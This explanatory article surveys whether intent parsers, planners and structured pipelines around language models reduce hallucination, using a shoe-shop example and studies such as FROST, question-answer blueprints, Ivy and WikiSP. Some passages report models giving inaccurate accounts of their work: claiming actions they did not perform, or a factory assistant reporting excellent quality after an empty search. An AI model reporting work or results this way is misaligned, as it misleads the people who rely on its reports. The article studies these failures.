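# Putting an intent parser or planner around a language model: does it reduce hallucination?

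## What these systems are and what counts as hallucination

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes present invented content as fact, which researchers call hallucination. One response is to add a separate component that works out what the user wants or what the answer should contain, so that the model only reads the request or words the reply. The approach predates language models. Travel-planning programs of the 1970s worked from an explicit record of what the traveller had asked for, and many current assistants still do, with a language model as one component.

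In an invented example, a customer of a British shoe shop asks on 20 May for the last day to return boots bought on "3/5". The shop accepts returns up to 30 days after purchase. The day comes first in British dates, so the customer bought the boots on 3 May and has until 2 June to return them. To answer correctly, a system must interpret the message, find the shop's rule and calculate the date, and it can go wrong at each step.

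### How a language model comes to state things that nothing supports

A language model handles text in small pieces, roughly words or parts of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Nobody writes the rules for this by hand. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models learn their own strategies while training on large amounts of data, and these are encoded in billions of computations per word that the developers mostly do not understand. No step in the loop looks anything up. If a bare model is asked the boots question, "2 June" and "2 July" are both fluent ways to finish the sentence.

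Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave a mathematical account of why training leaves false continuations probable. They compared two tasks, producing valid statements and merely sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Producing is in a sense the harder of the two, so errors in sorting put a floor under errors in producing:

g ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here g is the share of a model's output that is wrong, and c is the same model's error rate when it is used to classify statements as valid or erroneous, given an equal mix of both. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible-sounding valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in the model's probabilities and is small after the first stage of training. Any one person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. If no pattern in the data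 separates right dates from wrong ones, c approaches one half and the lower bound on g approaches 1. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished the first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A small shop's return policy is the same kind of fact. The training text contains many return policies, so 14, 30 and 60 days all look normal, but this shop's policy may appear once or never. The date a particular customer bought a pair of boots will not appear.

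Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits doubt. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues count retrieval and tool use among the effective remedies, but add that the problem persists even in the best models.

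*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. One is training on human preferences, which may contribute because raters prefer replies that agree with them. The other is a proof that no model can avoid hallucination on every input. As Cossio (2025) summarises it in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, for any computable model one can construct a "truth" that differs from the model's output on infinitely many inputs. The proof defines hallucination as any output other than the single correct one, so an honest "I don't know" would usually count. It rules out a model that is right about everything but doesn't give an error rate, so it is of little use to a shop with one return rule.

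### Unfaithful text, false text and invented actions

A hallucination, or fabrication, is output that is presented as fact but supported by neither the supplied sources nor real-world evidence. Published definitions vary, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the everyday definition of hallucinations as plausible but false statements. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead judge output against the model's input and training data. Output that conflicts with the input text or is not supported by it is "intrinsic" hallucination. Output that is inconsistent with the training data is "extrinsic" hallucination. They treat plain falsehood as a separate problem, factuality. In one of their examples, a model with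 training data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is false after the Paris games, but they do not count it as hallucination because it agrees with the training data. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of the opposite case, in which a supplied text gives 2001 as the founding year of Google and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the source.

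Suppose the shop's return policy is in the model's input. A reply that gives 60 days contradicts the policy, and a reply that adds free return postage goes beyond it. Anyone can catch both errors by comparing the reply with the policy. If the model has no policy to read and writes 60 days, the checker has to know the correct answer from another source. Hallucination rates from these two kinds of check should not be compared directly.

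Systems that can take actions can also fabricate actions and their inputs. A "tool" is a function a model can call, such as a database search, and its arguments are the values the model fills in. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate business software, separately labels invented argument values, actions the model reports but did not perform, and reports of success that contradict the evidence.

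An invented argument in a tool call can do more harm than an invented sentence because nobody sees it. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes a factory assistant that was asked about faults at the bonding station, whose identifier was S4. The model searched for "BOND-1", which wasn't in the database, got an empty result, and reported excellent quality at the station with the worst fault rate on the line that week. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that a range of models of its time were similarly poor at detecting wrong arguments. Wrong argument values reduced task success by more than 12% in most cases, whereas choosing the wrong tool reduced it by less than 8%, because the models often detected that error and picked another tool.

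A model can still make errors after a correct call returns a correct result. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) classifies these errors. If the shop's calculator correctly returns 2 June, the model might write 2 July, add that postage is free, leave out the date the customer asked for, or offer to book a courier when it has no means of booking one. The paper reports that such errors are widespread, but many of its examples contain errors that the researchers inserted to test detectors, so the make-up of the dataset is weak evidence of how often the errors occur in use.

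### The older pipeline, and the boots sent through it

Programs that help people with tasks used to divide the work among separate modules. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the design to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning system whose approach dominated the industry for more than 30 years. Leaving speech aside, the design has modules for language understanding, dialogue management and language generation.

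An intent parser turns a message into an intent, which is the task or question the message expresses, and values for slots, which are the named pieces of information the task needs. In the boots example, the intent is "find return deadline" and the slots are the item and the purchase date. The parser may be a handwritten grammar, a classifier trained on labelled sentences, or a language model. When the output is a formal expression that a program can run, such as a database query, this is called semantic parsing.

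Dialogue management decides what to do with the parse. In the simplest systems a runtime does this. A runtime is ordinary program code that keeps the state of the task and chooses the next step by fixed rules. In the classic routine Jurafsky and Martin describe, the system asks questions until every slot has a value, then queries the database and reports back. A planner decides which steps to take, or what a text will say and in what order, before the writing starts. It can follow fixed rules or be a model itself.

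The last step of generation is realisation, which puts the chosen content into natural language. Early systems used templates such as "You can return your [item] until [date]". A system using this template can't add a rule about postage because it fills in only the item and the date.

Here are three runs of the boots question. In the first, everything works. In the second, the parse is right, but a language model supplies the return window from its training. In the third, the parser reads the date in the American order, with the month before the day.

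| | Correct run | Invented rule | Misparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase date after parsing | 3 May | 3 May | 5 March |
| Return window | 30 days, from the shop's records | 60 days, from the model | 30 days, from the shop's records |
| Last day in the reply | 2 June | 2 July | 4 April |

The invented rule is a hallucination. The customer may turn up in late June and find that the shop refuses the boots. Reading "3/5" as 5 March is a misparse, which means the system misreads the request and may then correctly answer a different question from the one asked. Here the rule is real and the arithmetic is right, but on 20 May the system tells the customer that the deadline passed more than six weeks ago, so the customer keeps boots that the shop would have taken back for another 13 days.

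Some authors would count both inventions and misreadings as hallucinations. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) includes "goal understanding hallucinations", in which a system misinterprets what the user wants. This grouping is unhelpful for judging parsers, because a parser may well remove inventions but add misreadings, and a single total would not show both changes.

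Pipeline builders have long guarded against misparses by asking the user to confirm. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three confidence thresholds. The system rejects the message below the first threshold, asks for explicit confirmation above it ("You bought them on 3 May, is that correct?"), only repeats the value in passing above the second, and goes ahead without confirming above the third. The scheme depends on the parser's confidence being low when its parse is wrong. A parser built for American dates might misread the date as 5 March with complete confidence. Even then, the customer has a chance to object if the reply mentions the purchase date and not only the deadline.

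Some messages match none of the system's intents, as is probably the case when a customer asks whether a broken zip extends the 30 days. Coverage is the share of requests that the structured path can handle, and the fallback is what the system does with the rest: refuse, ask a question, hand over to a person, or let a language model answer freely. *Control in Hybrid Chatbots* (Rüdel and Leidner, 2023) describes a commercial platform from Kauz, the German company that Rüdel founded, in which a rule-based parser searches curated fact sheets and tracks whether the information it finds is conclusive. The designer chooses whether the system calls the language model whenever the findings are inconclusive, or only when the parser has found nothing relevant. The paper reports no measurements.

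### Where the language model goes

A language model can take over one or more of the pipeline's jobs, which are reading the message, deciding the next step, and writing the reply.

| Design | Reads the message | Decides the next step | Writes the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pipeline | grammar or classifier | runtime | template |
| Model as reader | language model | runtime | template |
| Model as writer | grammar or classifier | runtime or planner | language model |
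| Model as reader and writer | language model | runtime | language model |
| Separate model calls for each job | language model | language model | language model |
| Model with tools only | one language model does all three jobs | | |

In many current systems, the "parser" is itself a language model, so contrasting parsers sharply with models would misdescribe these systems. Bolshinsky, Kupiec and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* with function calling, the standard way a model invokes a tool. Asked about tomorrow's weather in Boston, the model outputs the name of a weather function with the place and date as arguments. This output is an intent with two slots, produced without a separate parser. Fixed lists of intents have also lost some favor, and their critics include Rasa, a maker of dialogue software.

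A scaffold is everything built around a language model to structure its work, including parsers, planners and runtimes. Scaffolds differ in how tightly their code constrains the model. In the strictest designs, the model chooses from a closed list and a program checks the choice, while in the loosest it can write any text and choose whether to call a tool.

### Why one might expect fewer fabrications

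The case for these designs rests on five premises.

1. Models fabricate mainly when they have to supply a fact from training. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues supports this for rare and arbitrary facts. It is less help with a model that contradicts a document in its own input.

2. The structured path gets the fact from somewhere better. The 30 days come from the shop's records and the deadline from date arithmetic. If the records are out of date the answer will be wrong, but nobody will have made it up.

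3. Filling in a parse leaves less room for invention than composing an answer, and a program can check the result. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built such a check into a system for reports on damaged medical devices. Before the model may write a damage narrative, the input must contain either the device type, serial number and category, or the category, a damage description and the party concerned. Otherwise the program blocks the writing. A check like this can establish that a value is present and permissible. It cannot establish that the user meant it, and 5 March is a perfectly good date.

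4. Wording the reply does not bring the invention back. A template satisfies this. A language model as writer may not, which is the lesson of *ToolHACE*, and checks after the writing catch only part of the trouble. Sigloch and Benzmüller's system detected over 83% of hallucinated structured items, such as dates and identifiers, and 72% of fabrications in free text.

5. Requests outside coverage do not end up with a model that answers freely. If they do, the fabrications have only moved to the fallback.

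Where all five hold, fabrications should fall, but the total number of wrong answers may not, because errors in reading the request compound with later errors. A language model with a search tool and no parser also gets its facts from the shop's records, so some of any benefit, perhaps most of it, may come from the records rather than the parser.

### What a fair test needs

To measure what the parser or planner contributes, an experiment needs an unscaffolded baseline, which has the same language model, data, task and tools but lacks the parser, planner or runtime under test. If one arm uses a newer model, that alone could produce the whole difference. If only the scaffolded system sees a store's return policy, for example, the test measures the value of having the policy.

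Chethan's factory study shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. Chethan asked one model, Qwen3-32B, 72 questions under two conditions. When the model could type any text as a station identifier or other code, it invented 31 of the 72 values, or 43%. When it had to choose from values drawn from a structured description of the plant, it invented none. Chethan concedes that this was the weakest possible baseline, and that an ordinary list of permitted values would probably have removed most of the errors without the rest of the system. The counts are also hard to reconcile, because the paper includes 27 empty results in the 31 inventions in one place and adds them to the 31 in another. The study is good evidence that closed lists reduce invented values, but weak evidence that anything more elaborate reduces them further.

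Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *clem:todd*, come closer to the right design. They ran the same models on 117 booking tasks, with the same simulated customer, in three arrangements. These were a single model with tools, a pipeline of model calls in a fixed order, and a pipeline in which another model call chose the next module. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 81% of the bookings as a single model, 65% with the fixed pipeline and 84% with the flexible one. Qwen2.5-32B completed 71%, 41% and 68%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B completed only 9% as a single model, but 26% with the fixed pipeline and 24% with the flexible one. The fixed pipeline may have done worse because it was so simple, as the researchers acknowledge, and its modules worked without the full conversation. The experiment also counted completed bookings rather than fabrications, and a system can fail to complete a booking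 without inventing anything.

An evaluation also has to count refusals, because a program that answers "I don't know" to everything never fabricates. Bang and colleagues make the treatment of refusals a criterion for a benchmark of extrinsic hallucination. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shoe shop receives 100 questions. A bare model with access to the records answers all of them and fabricates in 10. A structured system declines 40, fabricates in 2 of the 60 it answers, and misparses another 4. The structured system fabricates in 2% of requests rather than 10%, but it gives the right answer to 54 customers, compared with 90 for the bare model.

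A scorer can detect the four misparses only with information about what the customers meant. A checker that compares each reply with the parsed request and the shop's records will pass "4 April", because that deadline is correct for a purchase on 5 March.

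## A plan before the text: summaries and tutoring explanations

The boots question depends on one rule and one date, but a summary of a long article has to convey many facts, and a language model can get any of them wrong. One remedy is to have a planner first list the content in a text plan, which is different from the plans of action that a solver can compute. For the boots, the text plan might read "bought: 3 May; last day to return: 2 June". A program can check this list against the shop's records far more easily than it can check a paragraph, and it can delete a wrong item before the customer sees anything. This helps only if the plan is right or a checker can correct it, and if the text then follows the plan.

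### Planning from a database

Programs that turned data into text traditionally planned what to say before wording it. Many neural systems of the late 2010s dropped the separate planner and learned to generate text directly from data. Their output was fluent but omitted, repeated and invented facts. In *Step-by-Step*, Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019) restored the separate planner. They used WebNLG, a collection of sets of up to seven database facts, each in a form such as "John, employer, IBM".

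Their planner is ordinary code. It lists the possible ways to divide the facts among sentences and order them, scores each by how closely it resembles human writers' choices, and picks the best. Even two facts, John's birthplace and his employer, allow 12 arrangements. Every plan contains each input fact exactly once, so it cannot omit or add facts. A neural translation system then turns the plan into English one sentence at a time. It writes placeholders for many of the names, and code fills these in from the database.

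The researchers also built the comparison system, a strong neural generator without a planner. Moryossef checked the texts both systems generated from 139 sets of facts, 440 facts in all, without knowing which system had produced each one.

| | With planner | Without planner |
|---|---|---|
| Facts expressed correctly | 417 | 360 |
| Facts omitted | 6 | 41 |
| Facts worded wrongly | 17 | 39 |
| Facts repeated or invented | 3 | 29 |

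Crowd workers found the two systems about equally fluent, so the planner did little harm to the style. But the guarantee covers only the plan. The neural writer included all the planned names in 98.9% of sentences about familiar kinds of facts, but in only 66.7% when the kinds of facts were absent from its training data. It could also include the right names but get the relationship between them wrong. An appendix of sample outputs, which includes texts from lower-ranked plans, contains the sentence "Apollo 8 was a crew member on William Anders". An older grammar-based system avoided such errors by design, though the crowd workers found it slightly less fluent.

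### Entity chains

Code can plan from a database because the information is already split into facts. An article is continuous prose, so later researchers had the neural network write the plan. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced a summariser called FROST, whose plan is an "entity chain". The chain lists the names, dates and numbers that the summary will mention, in order.

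To train it, the researchers took articles with human-written summaries, extracted the entities from each summary and put them in front of it as a list. They then trained PEGASUS, an existing summarisation model, to produce the list followed by the summary. Given an article d, the model first writes a chain c and then a summary s, so the probability of the whole output is

p(c, s | d) = p(c | d) × p(s | c, d)

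The summary depends on the chain, the article, and what the network learned in training, so the model can still write a name that is not in the chain.

The split does let a program edit the chain before the model writes a summary from it. The program deletes every entity, or part of one, that does not occur in the article. In one example, an article reported that the football club Walsall had signed a defender from Falkirk. The model's original chain was "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two", and its summary gave Liam Leahy a two-year deal. The program deleted "Liam" and "two", which were not in the article, and the model's new summary said that Walsall had signed "Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer".

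The player's first name was Luke, so the deletion removed an invented name. It also removed the contract's two-year length, which was missing from the article but correct according to the human-written summary. The program would have kept the mention of a free transfer whether or not the article supported it, because that mention contains no name, date or number.

Narayan and colleagues trained FROST on four collections: news highlights, one-sentence news summaries, chat dialogues and bills from the US Congress. They tested the deletion only on XSum, the collection of one-sentence news summaries. For about 7,800 of its 11,300 test articles, the human-written summary contains at least one entity that the article does not. A network trained on such summaries learns to add details that are not in the article. The researchers therefore also trained models on a filtered set, which kept only the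 62,700 of 204,000 training examples in which every entity in the summary occurs in the article.

The table separates the test articles in the same way. "Easier" articles contain every entity in their human summary, and "harder" ones lack at least one. The percentages are the share of entities in the model's summary that occur in the article. For the faithfulness ratings, three people scored each summary from 1 to 5, using 50 articles of each kind.

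| | Easier: entities in article | Easier: rating | Harder: entities in article | Harder: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training data, no plan | 80.0% | 4.20 | 36.1% | 3.15 |
| All training data, chain | 75.1% | 4.13 | 35.7% | 3.31 |
| All training data, chain with deletion | 94.3% | 4.09 | 74.6% | 3.53 |
| Filtered data, no plan | 88.7% | 4.39 | 50.1% | 3.37 |
| Filtered data, chain | 80.6% | 4.19 | 49.1% | 3.55 |
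| Filtered data, chain with deletion | 94.3% | 4.41 | 82.6% | 3.85 |

Writing a chain did not by itself make the entities more faithful. In all four comparisons, a smaller share of the entities appeared in the article than without a plan, though some of the differences were slight. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the model learns its plans from the same unreliable summaries.

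The deletion raised the share sharply, as expected, because the measure tests for almost exactly what the program deletes. Human ratings changed much less, and in one case fell slightly. No difference between a model with the deletion and the same model without it was statistically significant. Filtering and deletion together scored significantly higher than ordinary PEGASUS on the harder articles, 3.85 against 3.15. The deletion did better in three of the four comparisons using a classifier that estimates whether the article implies the summary, but the researchers did not consider the classifier reliable on the easier articles.

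Even after the deletion, about a quarter of the entities in the model's summaries of the harder articles did not appear in the articles when the model had trained on all the data. The program had removed such entities from the chain, so the model must have added most of them while writing. On the harder articles, the deletion also lowered a score for matching the entities in the human summaries from 52.1 to 33.7 out of 100, partly because the human summaries contain details that a faithful summariser should leave out. On the easier articles, the score rose from 63.0 to 64.4.

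### Question-answer blueprints

An entity chain can list Walsall, Falkirk and Leahy without recording who signed whom. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) built plans from question-answer pairs instead. For example, a plan for a text about a car includes the question "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" with the answer "Ford". Each pair expresses a whole fact, which a program can try to verify against the source.

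No summarisation dataset came with such plans, so the researchers derived them from the human-written summaries:

1. Software marks the names and noun phrases in a summary as possible answers, and a language model writes a question for each.
2. A check answers each question afresh and discards the pair if the answers differ. One question asked for the last year in which Shelby American built the car and had the answer 1970. It failed because the right answer was 1968.
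3. The software splits the summary into short statements and, for each, prefers a question whose answer comes at the end, where new information usually stands.
4. It removes pairs that overlap with others and sorts the rest in the order of the text.

For the Mustang summary, this reduced 18 pairs to four.

The researchers then trained LongT5, a model with 3 billion parameters, in several ways. The global version writes the whole blueprint before the summary. The iterative version plans one sentence, writes it, and then plans the next based on the text so far. A global plan gives an overview but makes the output longer. For summaries of television episodes, adding the blueprint raised the average length of the training text from 127 words to 598, while the models could write at most 512 tokens (word pieces). A third design used one model to write the blueprint and another to write the summary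 from the blueprint and the source.

The first number in each table cell is the percentage of summary sentences that a classifier labeled as supported by the source. The second is ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a human-written summary.

| | Answers from web pages | Wikipedia introductions | Television episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 82.5 / 61.4 | 56.1 / 41.0 | 8.4 / 31.2 |
| Global blueprint | 83.6 / 59.0 | 60.6 / 39.8 | 8.5 / 28.2 |
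| Iterative blueprint | 84.8 / 56.5 | 64.4 / 39.5 | 20.8 / 29.9 |
| Iterative blueprint with deletion | 85.5 / 56.3 | 66.6 / 38.8 | 24.1 / 28.1 |
| Separate planner and writer | 61.4 / 46.3 | 49.7 / 37.8 | 1.2 / 19.1 |

The iterative version improved support on all three collections, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but its summaries overlapped somewhat less with the human summaries. On the first two collections, they also answered fewer of the questions that the human summaries answered. Human judges choosing the best summary of web pages picked the model without a plan 49% of the time and the iterative version 30%. On the other two collections, the difference between these two models was not significant.

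Those judges assessed relevance and fluency but did not check the summaries against the sources, so the evidence on factuality comes from the classifier alone. Its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a separate dataset. The very low scores for television episodes probably partly reflect how hard it is to match a plot summary to dialogue that only implies the plot.

Much as in FROST, a program deletes question-answer pairs that the source cannot answer, and the model writes again. This deletion raised support a little further. However, the iterative version did about as well without it when limited to one question per sentence, scoring 85.7, 65.4 and 24.8. Much of the apparent benefit of checking may therefore come from shorter, simpler sentences.

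The separate planner scored worst of the LongT5 designs in the table, on both measures and all three collections. Narayan and colleagues attributed this to poor blueprints from the first model, which misled the second. A separate planner is easy to inspect, but if it is a neural network working from prose, it can hallucinate as readily as the model that writes the text.

### Plans that are false and plans that the text ignores

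A program can catch some fabricated plan items, but not all. In *Text-Blueprint*, Huot, Maynez and colleagues (2023) built a website where users can edit the model's blueprint before it writes. When they asked it why the sky is blue, the first question-answer pair in the blueprint was wrong. The answer appeared in the source documents, so a simple search would not have caught the error. When a user removed the pair, the resulting summary did not contain the error.

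*Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (Grenander, Varia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such plans help a small model. The researchers trained Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, to summarise short stories and television episodes. Some versions used question-answer blueprints, some used lists of the main events, and some used both. Two of the researchers then read five stories and checked the summaries claim by claim. The stories supported 75% of the claims from the model without a plan, and between 68% and 78% of the claims from the versions with one. The version that wrote an event list first followed it closely, and 92% of the list's points appeared in the summary. But the plans contained fabrications about as often as the summaries did.

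Five stories are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but automatic scores on the full test sets also showed no consistent gain. The result partly agrees with the earlier blueprint study, in which the global blueprint also barely changed the support score for television episodes. The gain in that study came from planning sentence by sentence. Grenander and colleagues tried an iterative version with event lists but dropped it after it scored poorly.

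The researchers then gave the small model better plans, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model from 2024, had written from the human summaries. About 98% of the points in these plans were faithful to those summaries. The share of supported claims rose to 85%, from 74% with the small model's own event lists, and coverage of the main events rose from 43% to 74%. But about 15% of the claims still had no support, and the researchers saw the model follow the plan for a while and then start making things up. Plans like these also wouldn't be available in ordinary use, where there is no human summary to base them on.

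Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested whether a larger model, GPT-4.1, could plan well enough without special training. They used 100 documents from each of eight collections. In one arrangement, the model wrote a short plan covering the subject, purpose, style and main information before summarizing. In another, it first wrote and answered questions about the document. The study used two automatic measures, AlignScore and SummaC, to estimate how well the summaries agreed with their sources.

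| | No examples in prompt: AlignScore / SummaC | Two examples in prompt: AlignScore / SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 72.2 / 34.1 | 57.6 / 35.3 |
| Plan first | 60.3 / 29.5 | 60.6 / 29.9 |
| Questions and answers first | 62.1 / 32.1 | 62.7 / 32.0 |

Without examples, the plain request scored higher than the planned versions on both AlignScore and SummaC. With examples, the planned versions scored higher on AlignScore, but the plain request still scored higher on SummaC. The exact figures should be treated with caution, because the published tables give another prompting method identical scores by dataset type with and without examples, which looks like a copying error. Even so, they show no sign of a dependable benefit from planning. GPT-5, a 2025 model that reasons internally before answering, had the best average on both measures with only a plain request, although without examples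 its lead over GPT-4.1 was very small. On the three collections where Yuan and Zhang varied how much it reasoned, agreement with the source fell as reasoning increased. Grenander and colleagues likewise found that asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to plan before summarising worked worse than asking for the summary directly.

Plans seem useful for writing long texts. In *LongEval* (2025), planned texts scored much higher overall than texts that models wrote directly. The scores covered length, redundancy and adherence to the required content, so we cannot tell from them whether planning reduced fabrication. Length also makes a plan harder to follow. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a system that writes a plan for each chapter of a book. The first chapter scored 73.1% for following its plan, and scores tended to decline as the book went on. The developers considered this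 too low for reliable book-length writing.

Training can make a model depend more heavily on its plan. In *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026), researchers rewarded models for keeping to a preliminary plan while solving mathematics problems. When they replaced the plan with one for a different problem, Qwen3-4B's accuracy, taking the most common of 16 answers, fell from 97.2% to 46.8%. An empty plan reduced it only to 94.2%, so the right plan added just three percentage points. Mathematics is a different task from summarisation, but any model that follows its plan closely will also follow the plan's mistakes.

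### A tutor that works from a hand-built model

People can avoid fabricated plans by writing the plan's content themselves. *Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation* (Dass, Bowlin and colleagues, 2026) describes Ivy, a tutoring system that answers questions about procedures in an online graduate course on artificial intelligence. For each skill, the team writes a Task-Method-Knowledge model. The task part gives the goal and the conditions that must hold before and after. The method part sets out the steps as a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The knowledge part defines the objects and how they relate.

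One skill covers a puzzle where three guards and three prisoners must cross a river in a small boat, with limits on the ratio of guards to prisoners on each bank. The method for sending a guard back has states for boarding, crossing and landing. Each move requires a safe arrangement of people, and an unsafe one leads to a failure state. This gives the language model each step and a reason for it.

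When a student asks a question, GPT-4o-mini first checks whether the question is about the skill. If it is, a search retrieves the most relevant entries from the hand-built Task-Method-Knowledge model. GPT-4o-mini drafts an answer from one entry, revises it using any others, and cuts what the student does not need. For other questions, a fallback searches the course material and answers without the Task-Method-Knowledge model.

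The evaluation compared four systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, on 20 questions, five for each of four skills. One system had no course material, and one could search the course transcripts. The other two were versions of Ivy, one with an informal model that described goals and methods but had no explicit states or conditions, and one with the formal model. The expert who had built each skill's model judged whether the answers for that skill were correct.

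| | Correct | Partly correct or unsure | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| With search of course transcripts | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Ivy, informal model | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Ivy, formal model | 13 | 3 | 4 |

Comparing the two versions of Ivy is the best test of the formal structure, and both versions gave the same number of correct answers. The formal version gave two more incorrect answers, a difference that means little with 20 questions. Its explanations were somewhat better organised. On a scale from 0 to 2, experts gave it 1.5 for breaking a problem into parts, against 1.3 for the informal version and 0.7 for the system with transcripts.

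The gap was much larger between systems that had hand-written descriptions of the skills and systems that did not. This suggests that the content of the descriptions mattered more than their formal structure, although the seven raters, who all belonged to the Ivy team, may also have favoured answers that resembled their own descriptions. The study counted incorrect answers rather than fabrications.

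The procedure published by Dass and colleagues puts entries from the formal model into a prompt and asks GPT-4o-mini to use them, but no step compares the finished answer with the entries. It therefore does not ensure their claim that with the formal model "the logic cannot drift". One of the paper's demonstrations contains the kind of error that such a comparison would catch. Asked what an operation called "mapping" requires, Ivy retrieved an entry that lists two inputs, a problem and a stored case. Its final answer listed three, because it also counted a value computed during the operation.

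## Questions translated into database queries: WikiSP

A tutor such as Ivy still relies on the language model for the facts in its final answer. If the model writes only a database query, a program can run the query and return the result. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with WikiSP, a parser for general-knowledge questions. The parser cannot make up a date or a person, but it can write the wrong query.

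### A question translated by hand

WikiSP draws on Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers edit. In 2023 Wikidata held over 12 billion facts about more than 100 million entities. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a property and a value. Names are ambiguous ("Lincoln" is a president, a make of car and several cities), so every entity has an ID beginning with Q and every property has one beginning with P. For example, Wikidata stores "Joe Biden, position held, US president" as Q6279, P39, Q11696.

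Queries in SPARQL, Wikidata's query language, are triples with blanks in them. Take the question "Which car models does General Motors make?" General Motors is Q81965 and "automobile model" is Q3231690. The property "manufacturer" is P176. Two more properties say what kind of thing something is: "instance of" (P31) and "subclass of" (P279). A name with a question mark stands for the unknown:

```
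SELECT ?car WHERE {
  ?car wdt:P31/wdt:P279* wd:Q3231690 .
  ?car wdt:P176 wd:Q81965 .
}
```

The first condition selects everything that is an automobile model or belongs to a subclass of automobile model. The second keeps only those that General Motors manufactures. The prefix "wdt" marks properties, and "wd" marks entities.

You can't tell what a number refers to by looking at it. If a model gets one digit of Q81965 wrong, the new number may not belong to anything, and the query will probably return no results. Or it may belong to another company, and the query will run normally and return that company's cars.

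### The parser and its fallback

WikiSP first passes the question to an entity linker, a program that finds the things a text mentions and looks up their ID numbers. Xu and colleagues used an existing linker, ReFinED. It recognises General Motors but misses "automobile model", which is not a name in the usual sense, so they trained it further on such terms.

The parser is a version of LLaMA, Meta's open language model, with 7 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues trained it on 2,431 questions with their correct queries, along with general examples of following instructions. It takes the question and the linker's findings and writes a query that uses names instead of numbers for properties and kinds of thing. The second condition above becomes `?car wdt:manufacturer wd:Q81965`. When the linker has missed an entity, the parser can copy the user's own words into the query, and ordinary code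 searches Wikidata for the entity's number. If several entities match, the code takes the most popular one.

A program then runs the query. If Wikidata returns nothing, the system falls back on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and begins the reply with "GPT-3 guesses that". If Wikidata returns an answer, the system shows the user that answer and how it interpreted the question. A user who notices a misinterpretation can reject the answer and get GPT-3's guess instead.

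The entity linker contributed more than the readable property names. Removing the linker lowered the share of exactly right answers on the development questions from 75.6% to 66.5%, while replacing the property names with numbers lowered it only to 73.6%. The model had probably learned many of the numbers it needed during training, since the development questions resemble the training questions.

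### What the combination gained

To test WikiSP, Xu and colleagues made WikiWebQuestions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google. An earlier dataset had paired these questions with queries for Freebase, a knowledge base that closed in 2015, and the researchers rewrote the queries for Wikidata. They dropped 9% of the questions, including those about countries' trade partners, which Wikidata does not list. The collection therefore understates how often users ask questions that Wikidata lacks the data to answer.

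The table also includes QALD-7, a small set of harder questions. An answer is exactly right if it contains every correct item and no others. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

| | Questions | Exactly right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiWebQuestions, development set | 454 | 75.6% | 76.9 |
| WikiWebQuestions, test set | 1,431 | 65.5% | 71.9 |
| QALD-7, test set | 50 | 38.0% | 43.6 |

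Developers consult a development set while they build a system, so the test set gives the better estimate. However, Xu and colleagues compared WikiSP with GPT-3 only on the development set and QALD-7. These are the development results:

| | GPT-3 alone | WikiSP with GPT-3 as fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer from Wikidata | – | 75.6% |
| Correct answer from GPT-3 | 66.4% | 15.2% |
| Incomplete answer from GPT-3 | 26.5% | 5.5% |
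| Wrong answer from GPT-3 | 7.1% | 3.7% |

On QALD-7, wrong answers fell from 18% to 12% and correct ones rose from 62% to 72%.

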